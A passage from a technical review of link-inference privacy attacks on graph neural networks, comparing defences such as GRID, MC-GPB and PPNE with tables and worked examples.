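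In the example, the link between Ben and Cal has a similarity of −0.50, so the owner skips it. For the link between Ana and Ben, Ana's total is 1.95 and Ben's is 1.45, so Ana becomes the core node. On Pubmed, this procedure selected 3,201 of 19,717 nodes. It cut the computation time from about twelve and a half hours to under two, and all eight of He and colleagues' attacks were less successful than when the owner altered every node.

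### What GRID achieves

The GRID experiments use three citation graphs, two chemical graphs and four types of GNN. The table shows attack AUCs against a GCN with θ = 0.4 and n = 3. Attack 0 uses posteriors alone, attack 1 adds a shadow dataset, and attack 6 uses the node features and part of the graph.

| Graph | Attack 0: before | with GRID | Attack 1: before | with GRID | Attack 6: before | with GRID |
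|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.942 | 0.691 | 0.965 | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.711 |
| Cora | 0.930 | 0.685 | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.964 | 0.704 |
| Pubmed | 0.869 | 0.675 | 0.885 | 0.706 | 0.970 | 0.708 |
| AIDS | 0.701 | 0.592 | 0.729 | 0.589 | 0.979 | 0.739 |
| ENZYMES | 0.631 | 0.564 | 0.745 | 0.602 | 0.891 | 0.681 |

This is a large reduction with no loss of accuracy, though an AUC of 0.7 is still well above guessing. For attack 6 on Citeseer, precision fell from 90% to 69%. If the test contained equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, a positive result used to multiply the odds of a link by about nine and now only about doubles them. The investigator from the earlier example, who initially put the chance of a link at one in ten, would now raise it to only 20% instead of 50%.

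GRID also protects links better than five other defences, including MemGuard, which adds noise to posteriors to prevent membership inference, and GAP, which adds noise during training to achieve differential privacy. When the average change per node on Citeseer was 0.2, attack 1 found 63% of links under GRID and between 79% and 92% under the others. GRID leaves more than half of the nodes unchanged, and the average includes them, so the core nodes change by about twice the average.

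The guarantee covers the labels but not the probabilities. A company that only wants to know whether an account is fake would notice no difference, but one that uses the probabilities to decide which accounts to investigate first might rank them differently. There is no such guarantee for privacy, and *GRID* acknowledges that the evidence for its privacy protection is experimental.

Some of those experiments probably overstate how well GRID works. In the Citeseer test, attack 6 had an AUC of 0.711, but He and colleagues reached 0.878 on that graph with the features alone. GRID does not alter the features, so an attacker could ignore the posteriors and do better. Similarly, the strongest combined attack by Wu, He and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.64 on Pubmed under GRID, but in their own tests they reached 0.889 with features and surrounding links, without using the model. The samples and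 setups differ, but gaps this large suggest that the attack classifiers still relied on posteriors that GRID had made misleading.

The AUC also depends on which unlinked pairs are used for comparison. GRID makes linked nodes resemble nodes three steps apart, which may still be more alike than a random pair, and this could explain part of the remaining AUC. Nodes two steps apart, which Song and colleagues use, would be a more informative comparison. Linked nodes might therefore even look less similar than nodes two steps apart, and an attacker could exploit that.

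### Attackers who know about GRID or alter inputs

GRID's designers also tested an attacker who knows the defence and the value of n. This attacker modifies attack 6 by labelling nodes three steps apart as linked when training the classifier, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised links.

| Graph | Ordinary attack 6 | Attacker who knows about GRID |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.711 | 0.792 |
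| Cora | 0.704 | 0.793 |
| Pubmed | 0.708 | 0.774 |
| AIDS | 0.739 | 0.723 |
| ENZYMES | 0.681 | 0.715 |

*GRID* cites the attack's precision, which fell below 60%, as evidence of resilience, but precision depends on the threshold, which an attacker can raise. The AUC improved on four of the five graphs, so knowing about the defence helped the attacker. This attacker also trained on deliberately wrong labels. A more natural approach would be to run GRID on a shadow graph and train on the altered posteriors with the correct labels. *GRID* acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist.

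Repeated queries should not help an attacker against GRID on a fixed graph, because the owner can compute the noise once, store it and return the same answer every time. If an attacker can add nodes, the graph is no longer fixed, and GRID recalculates the noise for the added nodes from their current neighbours. The GRID paper tests this on a GAT with LinkTeller and the infiltration attack.

On Cora, LinkTeller's precision fell from 83% to 58% and its recall from 85% to 75%. For infiltration, precision fell from 92% to 64% and recall from 94% to 83%. The changing noise creates false alarms, because the attacker mistakes it for a signal passing along a link, but it hides fewer real signals. The AUCs for LinkTeller are less reliable, because with GRID in place they match those of a different attack to two decimal places on all five graphs, which looks like a copying error. The tests don't include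 an attacker who repeats the edits to separate real signals from the noise.

### Defences for node membership

The same alteration to the predictions does not necessarily protect against both membership inference and link inference. Preventing membership inference requires making nodes from the training data look like nodes from outside it, whereas protecting links requires changing how pairs of nodes compare.

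*PriGraph* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The owner trains an auxiliary classifier to guide the defence, and a generator then searches for the smallest change to the model's output that lowers the attack's accuracy without harming node classification. Shen and colleagues report that this sharply reduces the accuracy of both membership and link inference.

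PriGraph's changes depend on a classifier that the owner trains, while GRID's target of matching more distant nodes does not. An attacker may use a different classifier or train one on the altered outputs, and a change that fools the owner's classifier might not fool the attacker's. Success against an attacker who has never seen the defence would therefore not show that PriGraph works against one who has.

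In *Do LLMs Offer a Robust Defense Mechanism Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Jnaini and Koulali (2025) use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to rewrite posteriors. They name GPT-4 as their language model, but the component they describe is a small network with about 12 million parameters that reads only the defended model's class scores or probabilities. It is trained to keep the correct class likely and spread the remaining probability more evenly. In their example, a posterior of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03 becomes 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15.

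The proposed defence has three versions. The first adds learned noise to a single model's output and is a posterior-only defence. The second trains another GNN on softened predictions, and the third combines the predictions of several GNNs, so both require more training than a posterior-only defence. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the attacker could identify an undefended model's training nodes with 96% to 98% accuracy. Adding noise cut this to between 45% and 48%, and retraining on softened predictions cut it to as low as 40.9% in one case. If half the tested nodes were training nodes, an attacker who reversed the answers in that case would be right 59% of the time.

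Jnaini and Koulali describe an attacker who practises on an undefended shadow model, but they don't test one who applies the defence to that model first. Hiding the probabilities altogether doesn't fully prevent membership inference. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports an attack that uses only predicted labels and reaches an accuracy of around 0.6 in most experiments.

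Jnaini and Koulali did not test link inference, and there is reason to doubt that the noise version would prevent it. The network rewrites each posterior without using information about the node's neighbours. If Ana and Ben have almost the same scores, their new posteriors will probably be almost the same too. Each new posterior would reveal less about whether that person was in the training data, but an attacker comparing the two would still see that they are alike.

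## Why altered predictions do not protect embeddings

A posterior-only defence changes what an attacker can learn from a model's predictions, but it has no effect on what an attacker can learn from the embeddings. The argument has four premises:

1. The model computes a node's posterior from its embedding.
2. The defence alters the posterior after that step, so the embedding stays the same.
3. Someone other than the owner can see the embeddings.
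4. The embeddings contain information about which nodes are linked.

Anyone who sees the embeddings can therefore infer links from them just as well as they could without the defence.

The first two premises describe how the models and the defences work. *GRID*, for example, adds noise to a trained model's predictions. Whether anyone else sees the embeddings depends on what the owner does with them, and how much the embeddings reveal about links varies with the graph and the model.

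The argument holds if embeddings reveal something about the links that the altered posteriors hide, even if the embeddings leak no more than unaltered posteriors do.

### Four nodes with the same posterior

Suppose a graph has four nodes, a, b, c and d, and two links, a–b and c–d. One round of mixing replaces each node's vector with the average of its own features and its neighbour's. The classifier head applies softmax to the first two numbers of the resulting embedding and does not use the third. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so if the two numbers are 3 and 0, the first probability is e³/(e³ + e⁰), or 0.953.

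| Node | Features | Embedding | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 1) | (0.953, 0.047) |
| b | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | (0.953, 0.047) |
| c | (3, 0, −2) | (3, 0, −1) | (0.953, 0.047) |
| d | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, −1) | (0.953, 0.047) |

All four posteriors are the same, so an attacker who compares them gets an AUC of 0.5. The embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 for each linked pair and (9 + 0 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for each unlinked pair. Every linked pair therefore scores higher than every unlinked pair, and the AUC is 1.

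These posteriors reveal nothing about the graph, because the first two features are 3 and 0 for every node and their averages are therefore 3 and 0 whichever nodes are linked. No defence that changes only the posteriors could make them reveal less. Even if the owner rounded them, added noise or stopped publishing them, the attack on the embeddings would work as well as before.

The features don't reveal the links either. Nodes b and d have identical features, so the features can't show whether a is linked to b or to d, and cosine similarity between features gives an AUC of 0.5. If the links were a–d and b–c instead, a's embedding would match d's. The embeddings gain information about links when the model mixes the features of linked nodes.

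We chose an extreme example, in which the head ignores the very number that reveals the links. But any head that turns a long embedding into a few probabilities has to discard some information. In the GCN that Zhou and colleagues trained on Cora, a linear head turns 16 numbers into seven class scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between those scores, so a posterior can reflect at most six independent combinations of the 16 numbers. Two embeddings can therefore differ in at least ten independent directions and still produce the same posterior. We can't tell by counting dimensions whether those directions contain information about links, because that depends on what the model has learned.

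### The data processing inequality

The example illustrates the data processing inequality, a general rule about mutual information. Mutual information, written I(U; V), measures how much knowing V reduces uncertainty about U. A result computed from V without further access to U cannot contain more information about U than V does. This holds even if the computation uses random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to U.

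Let A be the links, H the last embeddings, P the posteriors and P′ the altered posteriors. Then

$$I(A; P') \le I(A; P) \le I(A; H)$$

In the four-node example, suppose an attacker knows the features and that the nodes form two linked pairs. There are three possible pairings. If all three are equally likely, the posteriors provide no information about which is right, while the embeddings identify it with certainty and so provide log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information.

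One of the three pairings also shows that embeddings can reveal the links even when cosine similarity can't distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones. If the links were a–c and b–d, all four embeddings would be (3, 0, 0), so every pair would have a cosine similarity of 1 and the AUC would be 0.5. An attacker who knows the features could still work out the links, because no other pairing produces those embeddings. The inequality limits what the best attack could learn from the posteriors, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular similarity score will work better on embeddings.

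Each half of the inequality has its own condition. The right-hand half requires the head to compute the posteriors without using the graph again. Strictly, it also requires treating the head's trained weights as known, because the owner trained the head on the private graph too.

The left-hand half requires a defence that doesn't use the graph. Rounding and ordinary random noise don't use it, but GRID does, because it chooses each node's noise based on the node's neighbours. Its altered posteriors could in principle contain information about links that the original posteriors lacked. An attacker with the embeddings and the head's weights could compute the original posteriors and subtract them from the published ones to recover the noise exactly. It is unclear whether the noise would help to find links, but this attacker could use the original posteriors anyway.

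Zhou and colleagues apply the same inequality to attacks. If K is everything the attacker knows and Â is the attacker's reconstruction of the graph, then

$$I(A; \hat{A}) \le I(A; K)$$

When K includes the embeddings, this upper limit is at least I(A; H), and no alteration to the posteriors can bring it lower.

Another of their theorems concerns the same random features passing through a model twice, once with the real graph and once with a guessed graph. The mutual information between the two resulting sets of vectors cannot increase from one layer to the next. Because both graphs are fixed in the theorem, it doesn't measure what any layer reveals about the links, or prove that earlier layers reveal more.

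### When the output layer uses the graph again

In the original two-layer GCN, the second round of mixing happens in the output layer, so the model uses the links again after computing the embedding. The posterior can therefore contain information about links that the embedding doesn't.

Suppose nodes p, q, r and s each have a single feature, p is linked to q, and r is linked to s. The attacker wants to know whether q and r are also linked. Each round averages a node's value with its neighbours' values.

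| Node | Feature | After round 1, with or without the link | After round 2, without the link | After round 2, with the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| q | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The embeddings after the first round are the same whether or not q and r are linked, so no attack on them alone could detect the link. But the final output reveals it. Altering the output would be a sensible way to protect this link, even from someone who holds the embeddings.

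This example requires node r's feature to equal the average that q would have without the link, and q's feature to equal the corresponding average for r. Real features will rarely meet both conditions, so the first hidden layer will usually contain some trace of a link. But for this kind of model, the data processing inequality doesn't guarantee that the embeddings reveal at least as much as the posteriors, so we have to measure whether they do.

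### Embeddings and predictions on nine graphs

Zhou and colleagues compared embeddings and predictions for a two-layer GCN and for GPR-GNN, the model designed to handle heterophily. They again scored each pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors. Besides the citation, chemical and web graphs already described, they used Polblogs, a network of political blogs joined by hyperlinks, and USA and Brazil, two networks of airports joined by airline routes.

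| Graph | GCN: embeddings | GCN: predictions | GPR-GNN: embeddings | GPR-GNN: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.766 | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| Citeseer | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Polblogs | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| USA | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.628 | 0.275 |
| Brazil | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.815 | 0.528 |
| AIDS | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| Texas | 0.353 | 0.270 | 0.757 | 0.660 |
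| Cornell | 0.346 | 0.316 | 0.493 | 0.448 |
| Wisconsin | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.433 | 0.407 |

Embeddings have the higher AUC in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is the GCN on Polblogs, with 0.763 for embeddings and 0.772 for predictions. This exception doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because a dot product uses only some of the information in two vectors. The figures for embeddings also combine all the hidden layers, whereas the inequality concerns the last one.

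The count of 17 is misleading, though, because several AUCs are below 0.5. With GPR-GNN on USA, predictions give an AUC of 0.275 and embeddings give 0.628, but an attacker who realises that linked airports tend to have dissimilar predictions can reverse the prediction score and get 0.725. If we reverse every AUC below 0.5, embeddings give the higher AUC in only 12 of the 18 comparisons. Predictions then give the higher AUC on Polblogs, Texas and Cornell for the GCN, and on USA, Cornell and Wisconsin for GPR-GNN. As before, this assumes an attacker who knows which scores to reverse.

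Some of the largest gaps are also doubtful. GPR-GNN's predictions have an AUC of exactly 0.500 on Cora, Citeseer and AIDS. On Cora, comparing the true labels gives 0.816, so a model that classifies Cora well should produce predictions with a similar AUC. The 0.500 suggests that the predictions were nearly the same for every node, or that a numerical problem caused most pairs to tie. I wouldn't treat the gap on Cora, 0.663 against 0.5, as evidence that a well-trained GPR-GNN's predictions don't reveal links.

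Brazil is a more convincing case. The embeddings have an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.528 for the predictions and 0.601 for the true labels. The comparison with labels matters because a defence like GRID never changes the predicted class, so an attacker can still infer whatever the class alone reveals. On Brazil, the embeddings reveal considerably more than that. However, the score may partly reflect how busy each airport is. Dot products are larger for longer vectors, so if busy airports have longer embeddings, the attack will rank pairs of busy airports highly. Those pairs are more likely to be linked, but the attack might be poor at telling which of them are.

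These results support the premise that embeddings usually contain information about links, but not a general claim that embeddings leak more than predictions do under this simple score.

### Why linked nodes need not be alike beforehand

Similar embeddings can reveal links even when linked nodes do not start with similar features. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for sparse random graphs in which the features are unrelated to the links.

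A single round of averaging is the easiest way to see why. Suppose every node has a long list of random features, unrelated to any other node's. Any two lists then have a cosine similarity close to zero. If every node has four links, each embedding is the average of five lists, the node's own and its neighbours'.

- If u and v are linked but have no neighbours in common, both averages include u's list and v's list. Two of the five lists are shared, and the cosine similarity is about 0.4.
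- If u and v are not linked but have one neighbour in common, they share one list, and the similarity is about 0.2.
- If u and v are further apart, they share nothing, and the similarity is about 0.

The theorem extends this to linear GNNs, which mix and transform vectors but leave out the non-linear step. For a graph with n nodes and a model with L layers, there is a similarity threshold at which, with probability at least 1 − 2/n², the attack misses no links and has a false alarm rate of at most

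$$\frac{(C \log n)^{2L}}{n}$$

where C is a constant. The average number of links per node must grow no faster than log n. The feature lists must also be very long, and the weight matrix must not stretch some directions far more than others. Wu, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that real feature lists may not be long enough.

The false alarm rate approaches zero as the graph grows, so the AUC approaches 1. But the theorem doesn't guarantee high precision, because the number of unlinked pairs grows roughly with n². The bound still allows about n(C log n)^{2L}/2 false alarms, while the graph has only about n log n links, up to a constant. A one-layer model could therefore produce about log n times as many false alarms as links without violating the theorem. Most of these false alarms would presumably be pairs with a neighbour in common, like the pair with a similarity of 0.2 above.

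Wu, Fang and colleagues used real graphs to compare the cosine similarity of raw features with that of 128-dimensional embeddings from a two-layer GCN. The graphs included Squirrel, Chameleon and Actor, which are heterophilic; Products, a large Amazon graph; and Reddit, which is comparatively dense.

| Graph | Features | Embeddings before training | Embeddings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.462 | 0.873 | 0.794 |
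| Chameleon | 0.552 | 0.879 | 0.823 |
| Actor | 0.447 | 0.871 | 0.785 |
| Cora | 0.803 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Products | 0.520 | 0.996 | 0.945 |
| Reddit | 0.959 | 0.973 | 0.951 |

On the three heterophilic graphs, features are close to useless for finding links, but the trained embeddings give AUCs of about 0.8. This looks inconsistent with the GCN results of Zhou and colleagues on Texas and Cornell, where linked nodes had less similar embeddings than unlinked ones. Besides using different graphs, Zhou and colleagues measured similarity with dot products, which depend on vector length, and used embeddings of only 16 numbers. The two papers also differ on Cora, with AUCs of 0.978 and 0.766 for the same basic type of model. A low AUC from a dot product is therefore weak evidence that embeddings are safe.

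The attack also has limits. On Reddit, the trained embeddings are slightly worse than the features for inferring links, so an attacker who has the features gains nothing from comparing embeddings this way. Wu, Fang and colleagues also prove that the attack keeps making errors on dense graphs made up of a few groups, however large the graph is.

In one of the paper's experiments, the graph has three groups, and two nodes are linked with probability 0.3 if they are in the same group and 0.05 if they are not. With 1,000 nodes, each node has about 133 links, and two nodes in the same group have about 32 neighbours in common. A link between them adds two more shared lists to their averages, but an attacker can hardly notice the extra two because the number of common neighbours varies by about five from pair to pair. Two nodes in different groups have only about 11 common neighbours, so the attacker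 can still tell which nodes belong to the same group. In such graphs, similar embeddings reveal groups much better than they reveal individual links.

### How leakage changes during training

In all six rows of the table above, embeddings leak more before training than after it. An untrained GCN has random weights and has seen no labels, but it already mixes the vectors of linked nodes, so training cannot be the original source of the leak. Wu, Fang and colleagues suggest that training makes the attack harder by distorting the weight matrices, so that similarity after the transformation indicates less reliably which features two nodes share.

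After each training epoch, Zhou and colleagues measured the two hidden layers and the predictions separately. For each, they compared the AUC for inferring links with the accuracy of the classifications the model could produce from it.

For a GCN on Cora, the AUC rose and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the model fitting local structure early and later shifting towards information more useful for classification. If so, an embedding exported halfway through training could reveal more than one from the finished model, at least to an attacker who uses dot products.

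The GCN followed a similar pattern on the heterophilic graph Cornell. With GPR-GNN, the AUC on Cornell dropped quickly as accuracy rose, while both increased on Cora. However, a falling AUC on Cornell is ambiguous, because below 0.5 a further drop helps an attacker who reverses the score.

The second hidden layer and the predictions always had the same accuracy, because the model computes the predictions directly from that layer. Their AUCs for links could still differ, because two sets of vectors can classify nodes equally well but reveal different amounts about links when an attacker compares pairs of them.

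### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have applied a posterior-only defence to a GNN and then attacked the same model's embeddings. The result of the main version of such an experiment would be predictable, because the attacker would receive exactly the same embeddings with and without the defence. That may be why nobody has reported it.

*Graph in the Vault* comes closest. It considers a recommender system that runs on a user's device, where the user can read the model's intermediate outputs. It reports attacks on the embeddings of an unprotected three-layer GCN and compares the results with those for a network trained on the features alone.

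| Graph and similarity measure | GCN embeddings | Features-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, Euclidean | 0.844 | 0.715 |
| Cora, cosine | 0.972 | 0.754 |
| Citeseer, Euclidean | 0.915 | 0.731 |
| Citeseer, cosine | 0.987 | 0.790 |

Some of the gap between the columns may be due to node class rather than individual links, because a GCN also classifies nodes better than a features-only network, and similarity between nodes of the same class raises the AUC on these graphs. But in tests by Zhou and colleagues, comparing the true labels on Cora gives an AUC of only about 0.82, so class alone is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.972. The choice of measure also matters, since switching from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity raises the AUC on Cora by 0.128.

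The last layer of this GCN uses the graph again, so the data processing inequality doesn't guarantee that the hidden layers reveal more about links than the output does, but they still leak a lot of this information.

*Graph in the Vault* proposes a system that publishes only the predicted class, which is a posterior-only measure, but also keeps every embedding computed from the private graph inside the secure hardware. The unprotected GCN in the table did not use label-only output. Adding it would probably have left the AUCs unchanged, because it would not have altered the embeddings, but the experiment did not test this.

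Studies of other attacks on embeddings don't test whether altering predictions protects against them either. *DM4Steal* (2024), which proposes a link inference attack based on a diffusion model, tests noise and differential privacy defences that alter the embeddings. The embedding models that Wang and Wang attacked don't produce posteriors. GRID's experiments cover only attackers who see predictions.

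A more useful experiment would give the attacker both the embeddings and the altered posteriors. With GRID, this would test whether the noise reveals anything about a node's neighbours. Another experiment could train one attack on the embeddings and another on GRID's altered predictions, then measure how much better the first performs on the same node pairs.

### If the embeddings never leave the owner

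The main objection is that many owners never share their embeddings. A company can run the model on its own servers and return only predictions. The third premise is then false, and the argument doesn't apply. GRID explicitly assumes an attacker who sees only predictions, so the argument doesn't refute its results. But an owner cannot rely on those results after sharing embeddings, for example with a search service or a federated learning partner.

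Links can leak even when the embeddings are private. LinkTeller, the attack by Wu, Long and colleagues, needs the model's predictions but not its embeddings. The same is true of the attack in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* that recovered every link from an undefended model. That attacker knows every node's features and roughly how many links there are, and can query the model without limit.

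When the embeddings stay private, protection depends entirely on the altered predictions, and so far it has been partial. GRID weakened LinkTeller without stopping it, and publishing only the predicted class made little difference to the attacks by Wu, He and colleagues on most of the graphs they tested.

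## Defences that change the graph or the embeddings

An owner who shares embeddings has to protect the embeddings themselves. The owner can add noise to the finished vectors, train the model so that its vectors reveal less, or alter the graph before training. Altering the graph has the widest effect because it affects everything the model computes from that graph. It can also harm the model most, because the model learns from a partly wrong graph.

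### Adding noise to the least important numbers

Wang and Wang found that adding noise to whole embeddings, or to the training process, made the embeddings much less useful. They therefore add noise only to the positions in the vectors that matter least for classifying nodes. The owner:

1. trains a classifier to predict each node's class from its embedding
2. ranks the positions by how much the classifier relies on them
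3. adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to a chosen share of the lowest-ranked positions

They tried three ways of ranking the embedding positions. Permutation importance shuffles one position's values among the nodes and measures how much accuracy drops. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for each prediction among the positions. Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) builds a decision tree and measures how well each position separates the classes.

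The noise has little effect on classification because the classifier hardly uses the noisy positions. It disrupts the attack more because the attack compares embeddings using a dot product or a Euclidean distance, which counts every position equally. In the earlier example, Ana's embedding was (2, 0), Ben's was (1.5, 1) and Cal's was (−1, 2). Suppose each vector also has a third number close to zero, and the noise changes it to 3 for Ana, −3 for Ben and 3 for Cal.

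| Pair | Friends? | Dot product before | Dot product after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | yes | 3 | −6 |
| Ben and Cal | yes | 0.5 | −8.5 |
| Ana and Cal | no | −2 | 7 |

On Cora, the attack with a shadow graph classified between 82% and 96% of pairs correctly without noise, depending on the embedding method. Adding noise with a scale of 1 to a fifth of the positions reduced its accuracy to as low as 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The three rankings protected links about equally well.

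Wang and Wang compared this defence with two that act during training. One adds noise to the gradients. The other, adversarial regularisation, trains the embedding model against a second network that tries to detect links. For each defence, they varied the strength, plotted protection (one minus the attack's accuracy) against the AUC of node classification, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area is better. These are the results on Cora:

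| Embedding method | Noise chosen by MDI | Noise in training | Adversarial regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.258 | 0.211 | 0.177 |
| DeepWalk | 0.341 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| LINE | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.312 |
| GAE | 0.252 | 0.042 | 0.159 |

Comparisons only make sense within a row, because an embedding that leaks more to begin with leaves more room for improvement. Selective noise did best in every row, though for LINE it was barely better than noise added during training.

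The loss of quality is small for node classification but may be larger for other uses, because node classification was used both to select the positions and to measure the loss. A service that recommends friends from the same embeddings might depend on positions that the classifier ignores.

An attacker could also discard the noisy positions. If the noise is large, those positions vary far more between nodes than the others do, so they should be easy to spot. Without the third number, the dot products for Ana, Ben and Cal return to 3, 0.5 and −2. The remaining four fifths of each embedding would probably still reveal many links, but Wang and Wang don't report a test of this attack.

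### Training the model to hide links

Zhou and colleagues designed a training method called MC-GPB that penalises a GNN when its layers reveal the graph. At each training step, the owner removes every link with a fixed probability and runs the model on the thinned graph. This random removal is called DropEdge. The owner then uses each layer's vectors to rebuild a graph of link probabilities, with the same formula that a graph autoencoder uses, and adjusts the weights to minimise

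$$\mathrm{CE}(\tilde P, Y) + \sum_{\ell} \beta_p^{(\ell)}\, d\big(\hat A^{(\ell)}, A\big) + \sum_{\ell} \beta_c^{(\ell)}\, d\big(\tilde H^{(\ell)}, \tilde H^{(\ell+1)}\big)$$

The tildes mark results from the thinned graph.

- The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It is low when the model gives high probability to the correct labels, Y.
- The second term compares the graph rebuilt from each layer, $\hat A^{(\ell)}$, with the real graph, including the links removed for that step. It is high when the rebuilt graph resembles the real one.
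- The third term is high when consecutive layers are very similar. Penalising this limits how much detail about particular links one layer passes to the next.

The β values set the weight of each penalty. The function d is CKA, a version of MC-GRA's HSIC measure that is unaffected by the overall scale of the numbers. A variant for heterophilic graphs, MC-GPB+, adds another penalty that counts only links between different classes.

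The next table shows the results for a two-layer GCN. The dot product uses only the embeddings, while MC-GRA, the attack that searches for a graph to match the released vectors, uses features, embeddings and the model's weights. I calculated the original accuracies from the reported changes.

| Graph | Dot product AUC: before | after | MC-GRA AUC: before | after | Accuracy: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
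| Cora | 0.766 | 0.706 | 0.864 | 0.816 | 76% | 73% |
| Citeseer | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.912 | 0.871 | 63% | 60% |
| Polblogs | 0.763 | 0.724 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 84% | 83% |
| USA | 0.850 | 0.716 | 0.883 | 0.841 | 47% | 39% |
| Brazil | 0.758 | 0.745 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 77% | 81% |
| AIDS | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.574 | 0.503 | 67% | 67% |
| Texas | 0.353 | 0.156 | 0.752 | 0.635 | 62% | 71% |
| Cornell | 0.346 | 0.252 | 0.697 | 0.575 | 47% | 69% |
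| Wisconsin | 0.574 | 0.372 | 0.835 | 0.639 | 57% | 58% |

On Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, the defence lowers the model's accuracy by one to three percentage points and weakens both attacks, but MC-GRA still has an AUC of at least 0.748. On USA, accuracy falls by 8 points.

On the three web graphs, the defence makes links easier to infer for an attacker who can choose the score's direction. Zhou and colleagues count the fall in AUC from 0.353 to 0.156 on Texas as a 56% reduction in leakage, but the AUC of the reversed score rises from 0.647 to 0.844. This simple reversed comparison beats MC-GRA, whose AUC on Texas fell to 0.635. The reversed AUC also rises on Cornell, from 0.654 to 0.748, and on Wisconsin the AUC in the better direction rises from 0.574 to 0.628.

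A likely reason is that the protected models classify these graphs better. Links on the web graphs mostly join pages of different classes, so dropping some of them may help a GCN keep the classes apart, which would make linked pages even less alike.

The protection also varies with the type of GNN. On Polblogs, link inference against a protected two-layer GAT had an AUC of 0.654 using its predictions but 0.901 using its embeddings, so an owner who checked only the predictions would badly underestimate the leakage.

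Some of the GPR-GNN results are hard to reconcile. On USA, the dot-product AUCs and the accuracy are the same with and without the defence, which suggests the model barely changed. Yet the AUC of MC-GRA with features and predictions falls from 0.897 to 0.443. An attack on an unchanged model should have worked as well as before, so the two sets of results may come from differently trained models.

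DropEdge appears to be essential. Without it, the attack on the protected GCN's embeddings on the USA dataset had an AUC of 0.861 instead of 0.716, and the model's accuracy fell from 39% to 26%. Zhou and colleagues argue that randomly removing edges stabilises training while the penalties steer it towards privacy. They did not test DropEdge alone, so it is unclear how much protection the penalties add.

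They also acknowledge that the defence has no formal guarantee and that they did not fully test it against attackers who know how it works. Such an attacker could average over the random link removal when matching layers, or train a classifier to find links from patterns the penalty misses, since the penalty only targets links that similarity reveals.

### Altering links before computing embeddings

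Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Privacy-Preserving Network Embedding against Private Link Inference Attacks*, consider a network with both public and hidden links, such as Facebook, where users can hide friendships. Suppose Ana and Ben hide their friendship but openly list the same ten friends. An embedding method that uses only the public links will still give them similar vectors, because they share those ten links.

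Their defence, PPNE, adds or removes public links, computes embeddings from the altered graph and releases only those embeddings. Removing some of Ana's public friendships, for instance, would move her vector away from Ben's. To choose the changes, the owner measures privacy leakage as

$$\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{hidden}} h_i \cdot h_j \;-\; \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{unlinked}} h_i \cdot h_j$$

where the sums run over hidden links and a sample of unlinked pairs. For each possible change, the owner compares the reduction in leakage with how far the embeddings would move from the originals. The best change is the one that gives the most privacy for the least movement. The owner makes it and repeats the process. Measuring movement instead of performance on a particular task is meant to keep the embeddings useful for several purposes.

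Trying every possible change would be far too slow, because each one would require new embeddings. For DeepWalk and LINE, Han and colleagues use mathematical approximations to estimate the effects without retraining. They also consider only a random sample of changes in each round and, on large graphs, make many at once. A round on a simulated network of a million nodes took up to three hours. On Cora, which has 5,429 links, the process took about 3,000 rounds to settle, with one change per round.

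Han and colleagues tested PPNE on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and a Flickr network with 1.7 million nodes. On Cora and Citeseer, they hid 10% of the links. The attacker then used the cosine similarity between embeddings to distinguish the hidden links from an equal number of unlinked pairs. They measured the attacker's success by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.5 in this test.

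With DeepWalk on Cora, PPNE lowered the attack's average precision by about 0.2, while earlier methods that did as much harm to the embeddings lowered it by only 0.02. On Pubmed, PPNE reduced the attack's average precision to about 0.76, and the classification measure fell by around 5%. PPNE's advantage varied. On Citeseer with DeepWalk, its privacy score was about 82% better than the best alternative's in one comparison, but only 7% better in another.

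Han and colleagues argue that PPNE should also help against attackers who know some hidden links and train a classifier on them. They prove that the cosine attack is a special case of one such classifier, in which every position in the embeddings has equal weight. But the proof gives their argument little support, because training can produce better weights than equal ones. Weakening the cosine attack therefore doesn't show that the classifier will fail.

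The defence also assumes that the attacker sees only the released embeddings. If anyone can see the public links, an attacker could collect them, compute embeddings from the unaltered graph and ignore the protected embeddings.

### Learning which graph to publish

An owner may want to publish a graph rather than embeddings. Hidden links are still a problem, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, show by comparing three kinds of node pair on Cora:

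| Pair | Average number of steps apart | Cosine similarity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Visible link | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| Hidden link | 3.2 | 0.702 |
| No link | 7.0 | 0.499 |

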